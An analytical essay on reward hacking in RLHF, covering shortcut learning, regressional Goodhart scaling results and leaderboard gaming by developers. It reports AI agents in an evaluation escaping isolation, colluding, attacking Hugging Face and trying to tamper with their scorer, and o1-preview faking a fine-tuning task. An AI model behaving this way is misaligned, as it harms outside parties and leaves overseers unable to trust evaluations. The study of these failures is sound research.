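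Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. In RLHF, the reward model may do this, and the policy then inherits the error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways this could happen with length. Longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths it contains. Alternatively, length and quality might both result from how informative an answer is, in which case selecting longer answers need not improve quality.

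A shortcut explains why a reward model gives weight to a feature, while strategic classification takes that weight as given. The two accounts conflict only if reward weights are supposed to explain the whole change. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this position, arguing that optimising a single score amplifies the dimension of quality the reward model is most sensitive to, while the others get worse. If reward weights did explain the whole change, two features with equal weights should move equally far, even if one varied much more before training.

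Zhang and colleagues found that bold text and lists won about equally often and rose by similar amounts from very different starting points, which fits the weights-only account better than the concentration prediction. Singhal and colleagues' results on Stack are consistent with both accounts, because answers became shorter once balanced data removed the reward for length.

Umer and colleagues tried to keep any one dimension from dominating by replacing the single score with three, learned from the same kind of comparisons, and dividing each by its spread among eight answers to the same prompt. The resulting answers were about 15 per cent shorter than those produced by training on a conventional reward model of the same size. Their win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length and judged by GPT-4 Turbo, was 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for the conventional model's answers.

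The experiment suggests that balancing the dimensions helps, but it can't show whether reward weight or feature spread caused the imbalance. The method changes the effect of both weight and spread, which determines how easily a feature changes. If a dimension's score is a weight g times a feature with spread σ, the score has a spread of gσ. Dividing by gσ leaves an effective weight of 1/σ, so the formula for the shift changes from gσ²/β to σ/β. Every feature then moves by the same number of standard deviations, regardless of its original weight or spread. The method also increases the KL penalty when one dimension starts to dominate.

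Shortcut learning is a weaker explanation when people write the scoring rule by hand. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs simply for passing two tests, so no reward model had picked up a misleading correlation. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' policy split its solutions into more steps because the scoring formula counted the share of correct steps. The grader was a language model and may have had shortcuts of its own, but the extra points came from the formula's arithmetic.

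### Selecting the evaluator's mistakes

A policy can also score well through errors that have nothing to do with a recognisable feature. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring answer is selecting partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. If both vary independently along bell curves, the real share of any increase in the score is

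variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error varies as much as the quality does, half the apparent improvement is real. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law.

To measure what happens under heavy optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They instead had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality.

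True quality rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true quality closely followed

a × d − b × d²,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

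Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. Even so, the relationship between the small model's score and true quality was similar under best-of-n and PPO, though PPO reached a higher peak in true quality. This is strong evidence that a high score can fail to reflect true quality even when the policy neither adapts to its evaluator nor plans to deceive it.

Another result favours selection. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its score and its true quality was almost as large. If the policies had been working out how to fool the reward model, the more capable one should have done it better. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas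 might fail for models that could.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality, because in the simple model above a higher score always means higher quality on average, even if the improvement is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers outside the reward model's training data, where its judgements become unreliable. That explanation again involves systematic errors, such as the length shortcut.

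If developers trained a new reward model on a fresh sample of comparisons, its random errors would be different, and so would the answers that exploited them, but shortcuts based on systematic errors from the annotators' habits would return. Answers grew longer on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, and all six evaluators that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred bold text, so these preferences look systematic. The same evaluators disagreed about emojis and links, so chance may explain more of those preferences.

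Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took the selection account further. In their model, each possible answer has a quality drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the policy knows about quality only through M comparisons. With a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed the smaller of

σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

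where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More comparisons help only slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller reward models trained on its labels. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true quality that optimisation reached. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm of M fitted about equally well. The fits use only the peaks, so they don't show how quality falls after overoptimisation. The experiments also chose among or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and the paper leaves human preferences and real policy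 training to future work.

Their theory involves no strategist, yet its first limit is the same as the best-response formula. Moving a bell curve's mean by d requires a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a budget of K allows a move of up to σ√(2K). This limit applies both to an agent that uses the budget optimally and to a procedure that selects among random answers, so measuring how the reward grows with KL divergence can't distinguish them. That helps the "as if" defence, but it also means a good fit isn't evidence of strategy.

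### Habits from before training

Some gaming may not be a response to the evaluator. Wen and colleagues' policy already invented evidence before RLHF, and Yao and colleagues found that base models already leaned towards the answer the user suggested. A researcher who examined only the finished models could mistake either behavior for an effect of human feedback.

The formula for ideal training starts from the reference policy's probabilities, so it already includes such habits. Habit is a rival explanation only if it is meant to explain the behaviour without the reward. That explanation predicts the same behaviour before and after training, whatever the scoring rule.

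Rahman and colleagues' results rule out habit alone as the explanation for solution steps, since the same starting model moved in opposite directions under different rules. Habit alone also can't explain why bold text went from almost absent to common. It is harder to rule out in the experiments on finished models, including those with impossible tests and puzzles with loopholes.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two behaviours that often go by that name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces an unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. For example, researchers asked o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to make a fine-tuning script run faster. After a few failed attempts, it had the script copy an existing model and add random noise to the weights to simulate fine-tuning.

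Either behaviour can occur without the other. A reward model can make a policy flatter its users even if the policy never cheats on a stated task, and models can learn to game tasks from documents about reward hacking. The essay also mentions speculation that well-designed rewards taught models to be persistent, and that this persistence turned into cheating when tasks were too hard. Cheating by a finished model therefore does not prove that an evaluator once rewarded cheating.

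### Measuring what is easy to measure

Researchers can count words or bullet points with a short program, but they need an expert or a reference answer to judge whether an argument is sound. They are therefore more likely to find gaming in surface features, even if deeper qualities changed just as much. Many surface features are also easy for a policy to change, so the published evidence could seem to support the concentration prediction only because those features are easier to measure.

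Why a researcher chose a feature matters most for the concentration prediction, because testing it means comparing different features. It matters less for rule-change and weak-evaluator tests, which compare the same feature under different conditions. Gao and colleagues also avoid part of the problem by measuring overall quality, which falls no matter which feature is responsible. But their method doesn't identify the feature, and it misses any mistake that the large reward model shares with the small ones.

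The usual measurements have missed some gaming. Williams and colleagues' harmful policies often looked normal on standard sycophancy tests, and Wen and colleagues needed paid readers to discover that wrong arguments had become more convincing. To test concentration more fairly, researchers would choose the features before training, include some that only experts can score, and report which features changed and which stayed the same.

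### What strategy would look like

Behaviour is evidence of strategy only if selection under the evaluator's actual rule would be unlikely to produce it. Treating different judges differently might qualify. Williams and colleagues' policies encouraged harmful urges only in vulnerable users, but both vulnerable and other users had rated them during training. Training could therefore have taught the policies to respond differently to each group's cues without reasoning about their audience. Stronger evidence would be a policy that read a description of an unfamiliar judge and worked out how to please them.

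Vaid's experiment comes closer to this, because GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule much more often, without retraining, after he added one sentence about what the checker would accept. However, the model may have treated the sentence as permission to ignore the earlier rule, in which case it was trying to follow instructions rather than exploit a checker.

A strategist can also prepare for a rule that nobody has applied yet, even if doing so lowers its score now. Ordinary training makes low-scoring answers less likely, so it discourages this. Selection under the current rule would therefore not easily explain such preparation, though earlier training under a different rule could have produced it.

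Accepting a loss to learn the rule is another sign of a strategist. In the lender's game, applicants already know the threshold and have nothing to investigate. An applicant who didn't know it might apply with three accounts to see what happened, even though rejection was likely. Training also produces information through trial and error, but the policy doesn't have to seek it. A policy that investigated deliberately would accept a loss with no immediate reward, then behave according to what it found.

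### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence about why the agents attacked.

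About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the answers the scorer checked for, but they believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days on elaborate efforts to get round that second check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the simple cheat would have worked. Selection under the actual scorer would have favoured the simple cheat, so the agents' beliefs about the scoring rule explain their behaviour much better than the rule itself does.

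Some agents also took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to help the others learn the rule. An agent in the lender's game would have no reason to take such a risk for someone else's benefit. The behavior makes more sense if the agents are treated as a single player, as in Hardt and colleagues' formal game, where one Contestant chooses the response for the whole population.

The lack of an honest solution fits the honest-alternative prediction, but little else about the incident resembles standard strategic classification. The agents didn't know the rule, and they chose a response that took more effort over an easier one. Later versions of the theory that allow mistaken beliefs fit the incident better. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system. The attempts to tamper with the scorer resemble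 this, but one incident can't show whether it begins at a threshold of capability.

The incident happened during an evaluation, so no training signal was shaping the agents' behaviour at the time, though earlier training may have taught them to persist or to look for weaknesses in scorers. METR based its account partly on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse these records, though it says such agents are often unreliable. The written reasoning may not fully reveal what drove the agents, but the costly experiments are evidence that doesn't depend on taking it at face value.

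Even if the agents were behaving strategically, they may have wanted only to pass the task in front of them. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reserves "reward seeker" for a model that cares about its training reward for its own sake, and its author knew of no observed example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" drive such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The attack is good evidence that agents can seek information about a scorer, but what led them to do so remains unknown.

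### Developers who play the leaderboard

The companies that build language models are strategists in the literal sense. They know how public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena work, can choose which models to enter, and benefit commercially from a high rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at once without having to publish them all. In the period the paper covers, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10. The paper's simulations suggest that testing many versions at once could explain why the same company sometimes took first place twice within a week.

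The advantage comes from the same arithmetic as best-of-n selection. If all the versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random error, the best of 10 will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 27 about 2. In practice, the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. Private testing becomes gaming to the extent that a company presents a lucky score as evidence of a better model.

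Meta's Llama 4 entry involved more than luck, because the company submitted a version of its Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes Chatbot Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then changed their policies. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that when they tested the public version, it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o. The customised version may have been better at pleasing voters, but its score was a poor guide to the public version.

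Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which covers his interview with the *Financial Times*, reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Here, people chose to make the behaviour depend on who was judging. LeCun was also criticising the company more broadly at the time, so his account is not neutral, but it is consistent with what the leaderboard's operators said about the customised entry.

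Truong, Wang and colleagues model this situation in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and award points, and the developer then chooses a model. If the tasks are fixed and public, the developer has no incentive to improve anything else. The developer can cause harm without faking its results, because real progress on the tested tasks may come at the expense of untested ones.

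Truong and colleagues prove that drawing a task at random from a private set can lead the developer to prepare more broadly. A developer that doesn't know what is in the set will work on any task it thinks might be there, including tasks the evaluator doesn't have. Training on scores alone doesn't have this effect on a policy, because a task that never comes up never affects its reward. Secrecy can therefore influence a developer through its beliefs about the test, much as a check that didn't exist influenced the OpenAI agents.

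The benefit fades if the evaluator repeatedly draws from the same set and publishes what it drew, because the developer learns what to expect and can specialise again. Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep adding new kinds of task to fill the gaps they discover. They tested the theory in a partly synthetic simulation built from an existing benchmark, and did not test it against the choices of real companies.
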